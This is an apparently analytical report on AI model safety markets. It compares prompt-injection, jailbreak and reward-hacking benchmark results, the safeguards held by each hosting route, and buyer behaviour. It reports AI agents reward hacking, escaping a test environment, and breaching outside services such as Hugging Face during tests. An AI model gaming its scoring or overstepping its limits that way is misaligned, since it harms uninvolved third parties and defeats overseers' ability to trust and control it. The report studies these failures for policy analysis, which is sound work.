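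The newest broad comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan opened in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan ran one of them to test agent hijacking, which it calls indirect prompt injection. Attackers succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's models did almost as well, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The rate for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7 per cent, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The worst result was 94.3 per cent, for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an American open-weight model.

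Another benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score without doing the task. For example, a customer might receive a program that passes its tests but doesn't work. Reward hacking occurred in 0.8 per cent of runs with GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1 per cent with Claude Opus 5.5. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had among the highest rates, but two closed American models, Grok 4.7 (50.9 per cent) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8 per cent), had higher rates than these.

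Gray Swan carries out private evaluations for AI labs and developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, though it says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes (Gray Swan, 2026). Nvidia's poor results suggest that the partnership did not bias the results in its favor. It is harder to rule out that labs that regularly hire Gray Swan have learned to defend against its kind of attack.

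Refusal rates can also be misleading, because a model that refused every request would get a perfect safety score but be useless. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes an index that corrects for this by pairing harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject. Like CAISI, Artificial Analysis runs open-weight models without extra filters and closed models through their developers' own services.

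Together, the independent tests support part of CAISI's conclusion. Anthropic and OpenAI consistently rank near the top, and DeepSeek and Moonshot usually rank well below them. The tests don't support a general claim that American models are safer than Chinese ones.

### What has gone wrong in practice

During 2026, agents made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into some online services, Vallance reports. No Chinese developer has a comparable incident on the public record. The closest case is Kimi K3, which escaped from a test environment run by the UK's AI Security Institute but did not try to breach other companies' websites, according to Ding and Anderson.

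The largest incident was the July attack on Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability and seem mainly to have been trying to find out how it was scored.

Anthropic's incidents were smaller. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed the breaches at the end of July. They happened during badly configured tests dating back to April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

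The strongest evidence against treating these companies as the careful developers is that their models attacked outsiders who had nothing to do with the tests. This happened even though the companies have large safety teams, published frameworks and the best test results.

The labs' defenders can reply that the public knows so much about these incidents because the labs investigated them. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and outside researchers at METR and Redwood Research published their own. A developer that monitored its agents less closely might have had similar accidents without noticing them, so DeepSeek's clean record is weak evidence that it is careful.

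The reply is only partly convincing. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its first breach about three months after it happened.

A better explanation for the difference is that more capable models can do more damage. Kimi K3 could not fully exploit any of the 41 software flaws that the British and American institutes gave it, while the best American models fully exploited about half. A careless developer with a weaker model may therefore cause fewer accidents than a careful developer with a stronger one. If so, Chinese developers will face the same danger as their models improve, and there is less public evidence that they are ready for it.

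The incidents also have limited relevance to which developer customers choose, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did this damage during internal tests, not while working for customers. Lindy's choice between Claude and DeepSeek had no effect on how Anthropic configured its tests. Customers still have reason to worry that an agent that breaks out of a test might also overstep its limits at work. Gray Swan's reward hacking results measure that risk more directly, and OpenAI and Anthropic do best on them.

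### Promises that the leading labs have dropped

The leading labs have also weakened their policies. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous abilities. Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

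Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or dropped safety commitments. All four companies used to prohibit military uses of their models but have gradually reversed that position since 2024. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, argues that companies once promised to release new systems only with suitable safety measures but now plan to release them even if they are demonstrably unsafe.

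This narrows the difference between these labs and their cheaper rivals, at least on paper. A lab that has abandoned its promise to pause is now close, on that point, to DeepSeek, which has no published framework and so had no such promise to weaken.

The condition about competitors means that competition can weaken a lab's safety policy even if the lab loses no customers. But the competitor that stops Anthropic from pausing is more likely to be OpenAI or Google than a low-priced Chinese developer, because Anthropic needs to lead its closest rivals, and Chinese models were months behind the American frontier in CAISI's tests.

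Some practices have moved the other way. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, Anthropic's framework commits it to outside audits, and OpenAI has agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Independent auditors would make it easier to tell whether a company follows its own policy, which disclosure grades and jailbreak tests cannot show.

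### Price, country and openness

The cases below show that a model can be cheap, Chinese, open-weight or unsafe without being all four, though much of the public argument treats these traits as going together. The prices for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 follow from the benchmark costs that Taboga reports, and the price for Grok 4.5 comes from a cost-per-task comparison that Willison describes.

| Model | Country | Weights | Price | Test result |
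|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | US | closed | from one of OpenAI's cheaper lines | hardest of 24 models to break in a public contest (Gray Swan) |
| Grok 4.5 | US | closed | at least 14 times DeepSeek V4 Flash per task | broken for $58 (FAR.AI) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | US | open | free to download | easiest of 24 models to break in the same contest (Gray Swan) |
| GLM-5.2 | China | open | about a fifth of GPT-5.6 Sol | no public hijacking attack worked (CAISI) |
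| Kimi K3 | China | open | about 70% of GPT-5.6 Sol | attempted offensive cyber tasks (UK AISI / CAISI) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | open | $1.98 per million output tokens | well below Claude on common tests (Ubicloud) |

These results come from different tests and don't amount to a ranking. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking but answered questions about biology too readily, so it was safer as an email assistant than as a public chatbot.

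Terra is the clearest evidence that a low price doesn't require weak safeguards. In the contest, people got past Terra's safeguards in 0.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 11.4 per cent for Nemotron. A large lab can develop its defences once and use them on all its models, including the cheap ones. Grok 4.5's customers paid far more than DeepSeek's, but its safeguards could be defeated for less than the price of a restaurant dinner.

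FAR.AI argues that every weakness it found has a defence that another developer already uses. If that is right, weak safeguards at a company as rich as xAI reflect its priorities. A small developer could more plausibly blame cost.

Of the three, openness is the most strongly linked to poor results. Open-weight models from both the United States and China did badly in Gray Swan's tests, perhaps because their developers rely on training alone, while closed models also have filters around them. But the open-weight GLM-5.2 did well against hijacking, and closed models from Google and xAI had the highest rates of reward hacking.

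The effect of a switch on safety depends as much on which developer loses the customer as on which one gains it. A company that moves from Claude to DeepSeek goes from the highest-rated developer to one of the lowest-rated, and the tests broadly agree with the ratings. But through July 2026, the developer that most clearly lost use on Vercel's gateway was Google, whose Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 to jailbreak. Moving an assistant from that model to DeepSeek probably loses less protection than moving it from Claude, and moving it from Grok to GLM-5.2 might make it safer.

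## Which safeguards remain when others host the model

Because Atlas Cloud runs the DeepSeek model that Lindy uses, nothing that DeepSeek does to police its own service affects Lindy's requests.

In its tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI distinguishes model-level from system-level safeguards. Model-level safeguards, mainly trained refusals, are part of the weights, so every copy of the model starts out with them. System-level safeguards, such as classifiers, run on the computers of whoever serves the model. A company that copies the weights doesn't get the developer's system-level safeguards, identity checks or account monitoring.

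### One request, four routes

Suppose someone asks a model to write code for breaking into a hospital's booking system.

On a closed model's API, the developer can identify the account that sent each request. A classifier may stop the request before the model reads it, the model may refuse, or a second classifier may catch the answer. If a user rewords the request fifty times, the developer can notice the pattern and close the account. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that the developer of a closed model can patch it or withdraw it if it proves hazardous. Developers don't always use these powers well, as the $58 jailbreak of Grok 4.5 shows.

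DeepSeek has the same powers over its own API, but the best-documented filters at Chinese developers block political topics. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek's R1, found that Chinese developers' web chatbots censored many questions that the downloaded models answered. The difference was especially clear for Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which censored little when the researchers ran it themselves. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the API for Alibaba's Qwen3 Max returned error codes for sensitive questions in a test about Taiwan, which suggests that a filter stopped them before they reached the model. A developer could use similar filters against requests for attack code, but these studies don't show whether any does.

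If someone uses an American host of DeepSeek's weights, the model's trained refusals still apply unless the host has changed the model. All other safeguards depend on the host. The host can close the person's account, but the person can then take the same request to another of the 22 hosts that sell DeepSeek V4 Pro. A ban from Anthropic is harder to get around, because Anthropic decides who may sell Claude.

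When users host a model themselves, no outside company sees their requests. CAISI points out that users who self-host an open-weight model can circumvent its safeguards, however well those safeguards resist jailbreaks. CAISI tested only with prompts, so it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

Developers of open-weight models can still set conditions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) notes that the licences of several popular model families, including DeepSeek's, restrict harmful uses, and argues that the field urgently needs tools to find out whether users comply. Some developers also ask for contact details before a download. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on sexual abuse imagery, observes that this can record who obtained a model but can't control what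 they do with it.

The table shows who controls each safeguard on each route. A company that controls a safeguard may still choose not to use it.

| Safeguard | Closed API | Chinese developer's API | US host of the same weights | Self-hosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Present | Present | Present, unless the host changes the model | Present until the user removes them |
| Input and output filters | Developer | Developer; the documented ones block political topics | Host or customer, if either adds them | User, who can switch them off |
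| Identity checks | Developer | Developer | Host | At most, contact details before download |
| Account monitoring | Developer | Developer | Host | No outside company |
| Power to cut off a user | Developer | Developer, on its own API | Host, on its own service | Nobody, though a cloud company can end a rental |
| Power to patch or withdraw the model | Developer, for all customers | Developer, on its own API only | Host, on its own service only | Nobody |

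The risk of self-hosting, which looks worst in the table, depends on who does it. Airbnb can put its own filters around Qwen and has good reason to watch what the model tells guests. The table's last column is a problem mainly when the user wants to do harm.

Cost also limits self-hosting. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter its weights alone would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that well-resourced actors pose most of the risk from stripping safeguards out of the largest open-weight models. Everyone else needs a host, so hosts have more power to prevent misuse of the largest models than of small ones that run on a laptop.

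Many self-hosters rent their computers from a cloud company, which could in theory watch for misuse. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers this much harder than monitoring a hosted model. Inspecting a customer's private computing might require new privacy technology and might not be legal or commercially viable. The cloud company could instead look for unusual patterns of computing, such as heavy use during a long search for software flaws, but legitimate work may look much the same.

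### Whether every host serves the same model

Even the first row of the table is less certain for hosts than it looks. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) notes that hosts can save money by serving a smaller or compressed version of the model they advertise. Its tests also included models to which the researchers had added a hidden instruction that weakened their safeguards. These tests show what a host could do without telling its customers, but they aren't evidence that any host has done it.

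*DiFR* (2025) checked five hosts of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model. The researchers sent each host the same 2,000 prompts, with the model set to always choose the most likely next word, and compared the answers with those of a reference copy. One host, Groq, matched the reference closely, but scores varied substantially across the five. Either heavy compression or a harmless difference in how a host formats conversations can cause a poor match. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) applied a related method to hosts of DeepSeek's models and also found differences between the hosts.

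Compression alone doesn't show that a host is careless. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers. CAISI first checked that the compressed model could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks.

These studies measure whether a host serves the right model, not whether it stops misuse. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares service across hosts using data from late 2025. It lists added safety layers as one possible difference between hosts offering a model under the same name, but its data can't separate them from other changes. Several of its authors work for the company that supplied the data.

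The route used to reach a model can also affect refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested 18 models on biology research questions and found that refusals clustered by provider. Nearly all of Anthropic's outright refusals carried the same reason code, which suggests a few standard responses rather than a separate judgment by the model each time. The researchers therefore attribute the pattern more to the route than to the model weights.

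A direct test would be to send the same harmful requests to DeepSeek's API and to each host of the same DeepSeek model. If the hosts served identical weights with the same settings, consistent differences in which requests were answered would come mostly from their filters. Measuring account monitoring would take longer, because a tester would have to imitate an abuser for days or weeks to see which companies noticed.

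### What Amazon offers

Amazon is one of the largest companies to host Chinese models. Its cloud business, AWS, sells access to them through a service called Bedrock. In February 2026, AWS added six open-weight models to Bedrock, all from Chinese developers, according to its *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026).

Bedrock can log requests. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) explains that these logs can go to the customer's own storage and that the same controls cover OpenAI's models and others on the service. An employer can use the logs to see what its staff or AI agents did. But logging does not restrain a customer who is deliberately misusing the models. To stop that customer, AWS would have to look for misuse itself and close accounts.

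The same distinction applies to filters. AWS also sells Bedrock Guardrails, which filter harmful content and guard against attacks hidden in prompts. AWS's *DeepSeek-V3.1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock* presents "robust guardrails" as a benefit for customers who use DeepSeek-R1. IT168's *Moonshot's Kimi expands globally with AWS* (2026), a promotional article in Chinese, says the guardrails will apply to Kimi automatically. That could mean the filters are on from the first request, or only that they work with Kimi once a customer sets them up. Optional filters would help a company like Lindy protect its assistant, but someone who wanted attack code would leave them off.

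Other hosts set their own terms, so Amazon's arrangements are no guide to what Atlas Cloud or Doubleword does.

### The talks over Kimi K3

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but Moonshot wants large companies to pay when they host it. On 26 August 2026, Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* cited three people familiar with the negotiations, who said Moonshot was seeking up to 30 per cent of the revenue from K3 services on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds. One of the sources said the unresolved issues included the revenue split, access to data and how to audit the number of tokens used.

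Safeguards were not among the reported issues, though the companies may have discussed them, since the talks were private and at an early stage. Contracts like these could be useful for setting safety requirements. Moonshot has little influence over a host that downloads its weights, but it could require a paying partner to run filters or report serious abuse. The cloud companies could also ask Moonshot for safety test results before agreeing to sell the model.

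Microsoft's customers could already use K3 by then. TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) reported in July that Fireworks AI, a specialist host, was offering the model through Microsoft's platform. In such an arrangement, at least two companies could monitor an account, but each could assume the other was doing it.

The talks with Amazon led to a deal, and K3 became generally available on Bedrock on 18 September. Lü (2026) reports in *Kimi's revenue sharing with overseas clouds takes effect* (in Chinese) that Amazon will share revenue with Moonshot. According to Báo Mới's *AWS's Amazon Bedrock officially integrates Kimi K3* (in Vietnamese), K3 has the same access controls, encryption and auditing on Bedrock as closed models. These measures mainly protect the customer's data and help the customer control its own staff. They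 do less to protect people outside the company from a user who attacks them with K3's help.

### Data location and misuse

A company that uses an American host can avoid sending its text to China. AWS doesn't share customers' requests or the models' answers with the developers, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported when Bedrock added new models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. This is a large advantage for a product that reads people's email.

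When others host the model, the developer also can't notice misuse. If a Bedrock customer asks K3 for attack code, Moonshot doesn't see the request, and any filters on Moonshot's own API don't apply. The "data access" that Moonshot and the cloud providers were discussing could change this, depending on what it covers. If Moonshot could read customers' requests, it could look for abuse, but American companies would again be sending their text to China. Token counts alone would let Moonshot check its payments but not detect misuse.

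It is hard to say how much protection a customer loses by moving from a Chinese developer's API to an American host, because CAISI's tests covered neither route. DeepSeek's API might block requests that the model alone would answer. If its extra filters mostly block political questions, an American customer would lose little it wants to keep. Some censorship would remain after the move. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* notes that R1's political refusals also appear in models distilled from it, which suggests that they come partly from training.

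Lindy, by contrast, was moving from American closed models to a Chinese model on an American host. Its data would have stayed out of China's reach either way, but Lindy gave up whatever classifiers and account monitoring Anthropic and Google provided. The main danger for an email assistant is hijacking, and protection against that depends more on the model's weights than on such safeguards, though a good filter at Atlas Cloud or Lindy could catch some attacks.

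### Competition and the cost of monitoring

All hosts of an open-weight model sell the same weights, so a host that raises its price to pay for monitoring charges customers more for answers they can get elsewhere. Anthropic can include the cost of safeguards in the price of Claude, and customers who want Claude have to pay that price.

This suggests that hosts will spend less on monitoring than developers of closed models do, though that is an inference from how the market works, not a measured result. The evidence on compressed models gives it some indirect support. A host willing to save money on quality, which customers can sometimes detect, would probably also save on monitoring, which they rarely see.

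The pressure on hosts to skip monitoring may be weaker than it sounds. Suppose a host charges $1 per million tokens, of which 20 cents is profit, and monitoring would cost 5 cents. Paying for monitoring out of profit would take a quarter of that profit. If the host instead raised its price to $1.05, it would sell about 5 per cent fewer tokens and make about 5 per cent less profit, based on the elasticity of −1.11 that Demirer and colleagues measured between hosts. It could survive that loss. But its largest customers may be much more sensitive to price than average, and a 30 per cent payment to Moonshot would leave less money for monitoring K3.

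*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models while they run and finds that major providers already use the underlying technology for 15 of them. Controls on the host's platform can keep working even when someone has removed the model's own refusals. A large host such as Amazon can also spread the cost of these controls over every model it sells, as a large lab does. But the paper finds that the available tools work only if the host cooperates and the user isn't highly skilled.

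One careful host can therefore protect its own customers' products, but it can't do much about someone who looks for the host with the fewest checks. Misuse of DeepSeek V4 Pro depends heavily on the least careful of its 22 hosts. If the cost of running K3 and Moonshot's demand for a share of revenue keep the number of K3 hosts small, those hosts could more easily agree on common rules for identity checks and bans, and users would find the rules harder to avoid.

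## Whether buyers pay for safety

A lab can recover the cost of its safeguards only if enough customers will pay more for a safer model, or stay with it when a cheaper one appears. A simple rule describes when a buyer gains by leaving:

saving > loss in quality + value the buyer places on the loss in safety

Suppose, using invented figures, that a company selling an email assistant pays $100,000 a month for a closed model and could run a cheaper one for $10,000. The cheaper model writes slightly worse emails, which would cost the company $30,000 a month in lost customers and extra engineering. It is also easier to hijack, so the chance of a serious hijacking would rise from 0.5 to 2 per cent a month. Each hijacking would cost the company $2 million, so its expected loss would rise by $30,000 a month. Hijacked assistants would also send phishing emails to strangers, at an expected cost to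 them of $50,000.

| Thousands of dollars a month | What the company counts | What everyone bears |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | +90 | +90 |
| Loss in quality | −30 | −30 |
| Expected harm to the company | −30 | −30 |
| Expected harm to strangers | 0 | −50 |
| Result of switching | +30 | −20 |

The company switches because it gains $30,000 by doing so, even though the switch does $50,000 of harm to strangers. It would stay only if courts, regulators or angry customers made it bear more than $30,000 of that harm, or 60 per cent.

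The company in the example values safety at $30,000 a month. If the cheaper model cost $50,000 instead of $10,000, the saving would no longer cover the two losses and the company would not switch. A switch therefore shows that the saving was larger than everything the buyer thought it was giving up, not that the buyer ignored safety.

Crivello told NPR that moving to DeepSeek had saved Lindy millions of dollars, so even a buyer that took hijacking seriously might have switched. Comment.io, a start-up that makes an editor for programmers and AI agents, applied the same rule and stayed with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its chief executive, Jon Gordner, said a cheaper model wasn't worth two or three extra weeks of fixing its mistakes. He also said Anthropic and OpenAI were selling subscriptions at a large discount, and he would start to consider Chinese models when the discounts ended. Both men talked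 about cost and quality, and neither is on record as putting a value on safety.

### Harms to the buyer and harms to strangers

The word "safety" covers harms that fall on very different people.

| Harm | Who bears most of it | Why the buyer might care |
|---|---|---|
| Leak of confidential data | The buyer and its customers | Direct loss, lawsuits, lost trust |
| Agent hijacking | The buyer, and anyone the hijacked agent then attacks | Stolen logins, damaged accounts |
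| Unreliable output | The buyer | Rework, refunds, bad decisions |
| Help with cyberattacks or weapons | Strangers | Only through the law, reputation or conscience |
| An agent that escapes its developer's control | Strangers, as at Hugging Face | The same, unless it happens in the buyer's own systems |

When an AI model harms someone other than its buyer, the buyer can still suffer through legal liability or damage to its reputation. This is most likely when the victim can trace the harm. For example, a customer who receives unqualified legal advice from a company's chatbot knows whom to sue. Victims of a cyberattack will rarely learn which model wrote the code.

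A buyer will pay to avoid the first three harms because it would bear the losses itself. In the example, a model that removed the extra risk of hijacking would be worth up to $30,000 a month more to the company.

Protection against the last two is much harder to sell. Suppose a lab's safeguards prevent $1 billion of damage a year to the American public, or roughly $3 for each of about 340 million people. A self-interested resident would pay at most $3 a year for the safeguards, and would get the same protection for free if others paid. A company buying a model to sort its own email has even less reason to pay for them, because its staff wouldn't ask the model for help with a weapon.

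If this reasoning is right, developers who compete for honest business customers are likely to work harder to prevent hijacking than misuse. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than misuse in CAISI's tests, which fits that pattern, but it is only one model and Z.ai may have had other reasons.

### Safety that buyers cannot see

A developer may earn nothing from protection, even when buyers want it. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) explain this problem for privacy in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*. Consumers can't tell which suppliers handle data safely, so they can't reward those that do, and prices give suppliers no incentive to provide more safety.

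Suppose a buyer would pay $3 extra for a model that resists hijacking, and adding that resistance costs the developer $1. Both should gain from the deal, but any developer can claim that its model is resistant. If the buyer thinks only half of such claims are true, a claim raises what she will pay by only $1.50, and a careless developer can make the same claim and collect the same $1.50 without doing the work. Once she thinks fewer than a third are true, the careful developer loses money on the extra work and has a reason to stop doing it.

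A company that buys the model with the best score on a coding benchmark can't assume that it is also hard to hijack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack on every model. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models weren't consistently harder to hijack.

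The contest also gives buyers a reason to care about the difference in robustness. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, so a criminal who gets past Claude's defences could probably reuse the attack against a less protected model. The reverse was not true, so an attack built for a weak model would often fail against Claude.

Public tests such as Gray Swan's have made the risk of hijacking easier to judge, but buyers must know the tests exist and guess how the results apply to their own product and host. Data handling is harder to check, since customers rarely find out who has read their requests. Published labels help only if they are accurate, and Erlei and colleagues note that researchers have found discrepancies between the privacy labels on Apple's platform and companies' actual policies.

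### What company buyers say

Surveys of companies give inconsistent answers. In 2024, 46 per cent of organisations named "security and safety considerations" as a reason for moving to a new model, according to a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures quoted in Willison (2024). That was the most common reason, just ahead of price (44 per cent) and performance (42 per cent).

Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at large companies and venture-backed start-ups in June and July 2025. According to heise's *Changing of the guard*, 61 per cent gave performance as a reason to switch, 36 per cent gave price, and 22 per cent gave security and compliance.

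These figures don't establish that interest in safety halved in a year. The wording changed from "security and safety" to "security and compliance", which leaves out some of what the earlier respondents may have had in mind. The later percentages may also come only from respondents who had changed vendor in the past year. That group was 11 per cent of the 2025 sample, or about 17 of 150 people, which would make the percentages very uncertain.

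*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) reports a survey of 100 senior executives at large companies, most with revenue above $1 billion. Just over a third preferred closed models. They cited how quickly closed models improve, their own shortage of AI staff and, to the authors' surprise, data security. About 80 per cent were comfortable buying directly from the labs instead of through a cloud company or another source, up from about 40 per cent in March 2024.

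This is the clearest sign in the surveys that trust helps the leading labs, but the trust seems to concern the buyers' own data. "Compliance" and "data security" both describe harms to the respondent, and neither survey separately reports concern about harm to strangers.

Both firms have a stake in the answers. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter, and Wang and colleagues work for a16z, which has invested in OpenAI. Wang and colleagues say their sample wasn't random and may over-represent companies that are advanced in their use of AI.

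### What people will pay in experiments

People can say in a survey that security matters without giving anything up for it. In a discrete choice experiment, they choose repeatedly between products that differ in several features at once, and researchers use those choices to infer how much people value each feature. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), which uses this method to study which ethical principles people want in AI systems, argues that it gives more reliable results than other ways of asking about preferences because people have to make trade-offs.

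*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports such an experiment, run in June 2026 with 1,999 American users of AI assistants. Each person chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans and could take neither. The plans varied in monthly price and in whether humans reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

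A feature's dollar value is its effect on people's choices divided by the effect of a one-dollar price change on those choices. People valued ruling out human review at $11.20 a month, ruling out sponsored answers at $6.46, and ruling out training on conversations at $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of ruling out human review rose to $15.24.

These are substantial amounts, but people's behaviour is harder to reconcile with them. More than 80 per cent of the users said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but roughly 60 per cent didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained on them, and only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Knowing the training policy predicted protective steps, such as deleting the chat history, better than concern did. We would expect this if users failed to act on their concern because they couldn't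 see how their data was handled, although people who already care about privacy may also be more likely to look up the policy.

Erlei and colleagues used small amounts of real money. Their 610 participants could use an AI shopping assistant that raised their immediate payoff but might leak their data to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would then make them a worse offer. Participants then bid for a label guaranteeing that the system in a second round would not leak their data. The label was worth about 15 coins, or 30 cents, to someone who cared only about money. People who had used the assistant bid 17.7 coins on average, compared with 13.6 for people who had not used it.

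Participants were therefore willing to pay roughly the full value of the protection. But a comparison group, which faced an equally large random charge instead of a leak, bid about as much to avoid it. People seem to have paid mostly to protect their own money, as the choice rule would also suggest.

The experiment also tested how people react to a risk of uncertain size. When participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30 per cent, about half used the assistant, the same share as in the comparison group. Among others who knew only that the chance lay between 10 and 50 per cent, 56 per cent of the comparison group used the assistant, but only 42 per cent did when a leak would expose their preferences, and 34 per cent when it would expose their age, gender and income. An uncertain risk therefore seems to put people off more than a known one, which gives a developer with good test results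 a commercial reason to publish them.

Buyers will probably pay less for real assurances than participants paid for the experiment's label. The label was perfectly accurate, everyone trusted it, and the loss it prevented was immediate and easy to calculate. Erlei and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on what a verified disclosure could achieve, and they cite earlier field experiments in which many consumers refused to pay even modest premiums for privacy.

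Neither experiment offered people a model that was harder to misuse against others. Zou's $11.20 is the price people put on keeping strangers out of their own conversations, so it doesn't measure their willingness to pay for safeguards against cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### Whether prices and market shares follow safety

The best evidence would come from buyers' behavior, but no published study appears to have tested whether safer models sell for higher prices or get more use when quality is held constant. Fradkin's open questions about the market include which features distinguish models for buyers. The price regression by Demirer and colleagues and Lisk's demand model both include measures of quality but no safety score.

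A researcher could add a measure of safety, such as the share of hijacking attempts that succeed. But Anthropic and OpenAI lead on safety, quality and brand, so it would be hard to tell whether customers were paying for safety or for the other two. It would help to compare models from the same developer that differ in safety, such as the two Alibaba models that had very different results in Holistic AI's jailbreak test.

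Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, come closest to measuring what buyers will pay for qualities that benchmarks don't measure. They looked for cases on OpenRouter in the summer of 2025 in which customers used a closed model although an open one was cheaper and scored better on benchmarks. If all these customers had switched, total spending on the platform would have fallen by 57 to 80 per cent, depending on how one matches the models.

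That is a large premium, and some of it may be for safety. Nagle and Yue list ten possible explanations, which their data cannot separate. Three concern safety at least partly: benchmarks may not measure it, buyers may want an established developer they can hold responsible, and they may worry about their data. The others include switching costs, brand loyalty and inattention. Inattention probably matters, because some customers could have made part of the saving by moving from an old GPT model to a newer, better and cheaper closed model, as Nagle and Yue point out. Those customers weren't paying that part of the premium for safety.

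Later data also count against safety as the main explanation. Open models rose from about a fifth of the tokens in Nagle and Yue's data to more than two-thirds of those in Tunguz's 2026 snapshot. Open models became much more capable in that time, but the Future of Life Institute's grade for DeepSeek fell. If many customers of closed models had been paying mainly for safety, they would have had little reason to switch. Some of the growth came from new customers, so this is only a rough test.

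Market position appears to follow safety grades among American businesses, but not among consumers. Anthropic has the institute's highest grade and the most paying companies in Ramp's data, and OpenAI is second on both. Mistral has the lowest grade, and Ramp reports that fewer than 1 per cent of American businesses pay for it. Among consumers, Zou found that ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 per cent of users, Gemini for 25 per cent and Claude for 7 per cent. The difference between the two markets suggests that something other than safety, such as Claude's strength in coding, decides most purchases.

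Survey data on trust also don't establish whether buyers pay for safety. Among the 592 people in Zou's survey who ranked both assistants, 59 per cent trusted Claude more than ChatGPT. Of the people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41 per cent placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 per cent of its users. Zou's data can't show whether using Claude raises people's trust in it or people who already trust it are more likely to use it. Even if use raises trust, a few months of pleasant conversation teach users little about how a company stores data or guards against misuse.

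A few forms of assurance have a market price. Anthropic adds 10 per cent for processing in the United States, and OpenAI adds 10 per cent for meeting a federal security standard. Both protect the customer's own data or help the customer obey the law.

### How customers reacted to the incidents

If buyers punish unsafe conduct, OpenAI and Anthropic should have lost customers after the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's own breaches became public in July 2026.

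Ramp's figures show no such loss. Ramp reported that the share of businesses on its platform paying Anthropic rose from 42.4 per cent in June, before the incidents, to 43.8 per cent in August, while the share paying OpenAI rose from 39.5 to 39.8 per cent. In October the shares reached 44.8 and 40.6 per cent, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia (2026). OpenAI grew more slowly than AI adoption overall in July and August, possibly because a few customers held back, but faster in September.

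Customers can also react by spending less, which these counts wouldn't show. Among the 1 per cent of firms that spend the most, spending per employee fell by 9.7 per cent in August, according to Ramp's first estimate. Ramp attributes the fall to summer holidays, price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic, and company rules that steer staff towards cheaper models, but doesn't mention the incidents.

US businesses didn't avoid the developer with the weakest safety record either. Ramp reports that in July xAI, which has an F for safety, had its fastest growth in a year, reaching 4 per cent of businesses.

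In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, without visibly losing business customers as a result. Its share of businesses rose from 19.5 per cent in January, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), to 34.4 per cent in April, when it passed OpenAI for the first time, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. Anthropic might have grown even faster had it kept the pledge, but any such effect was small compared with whatever was attracting customers.

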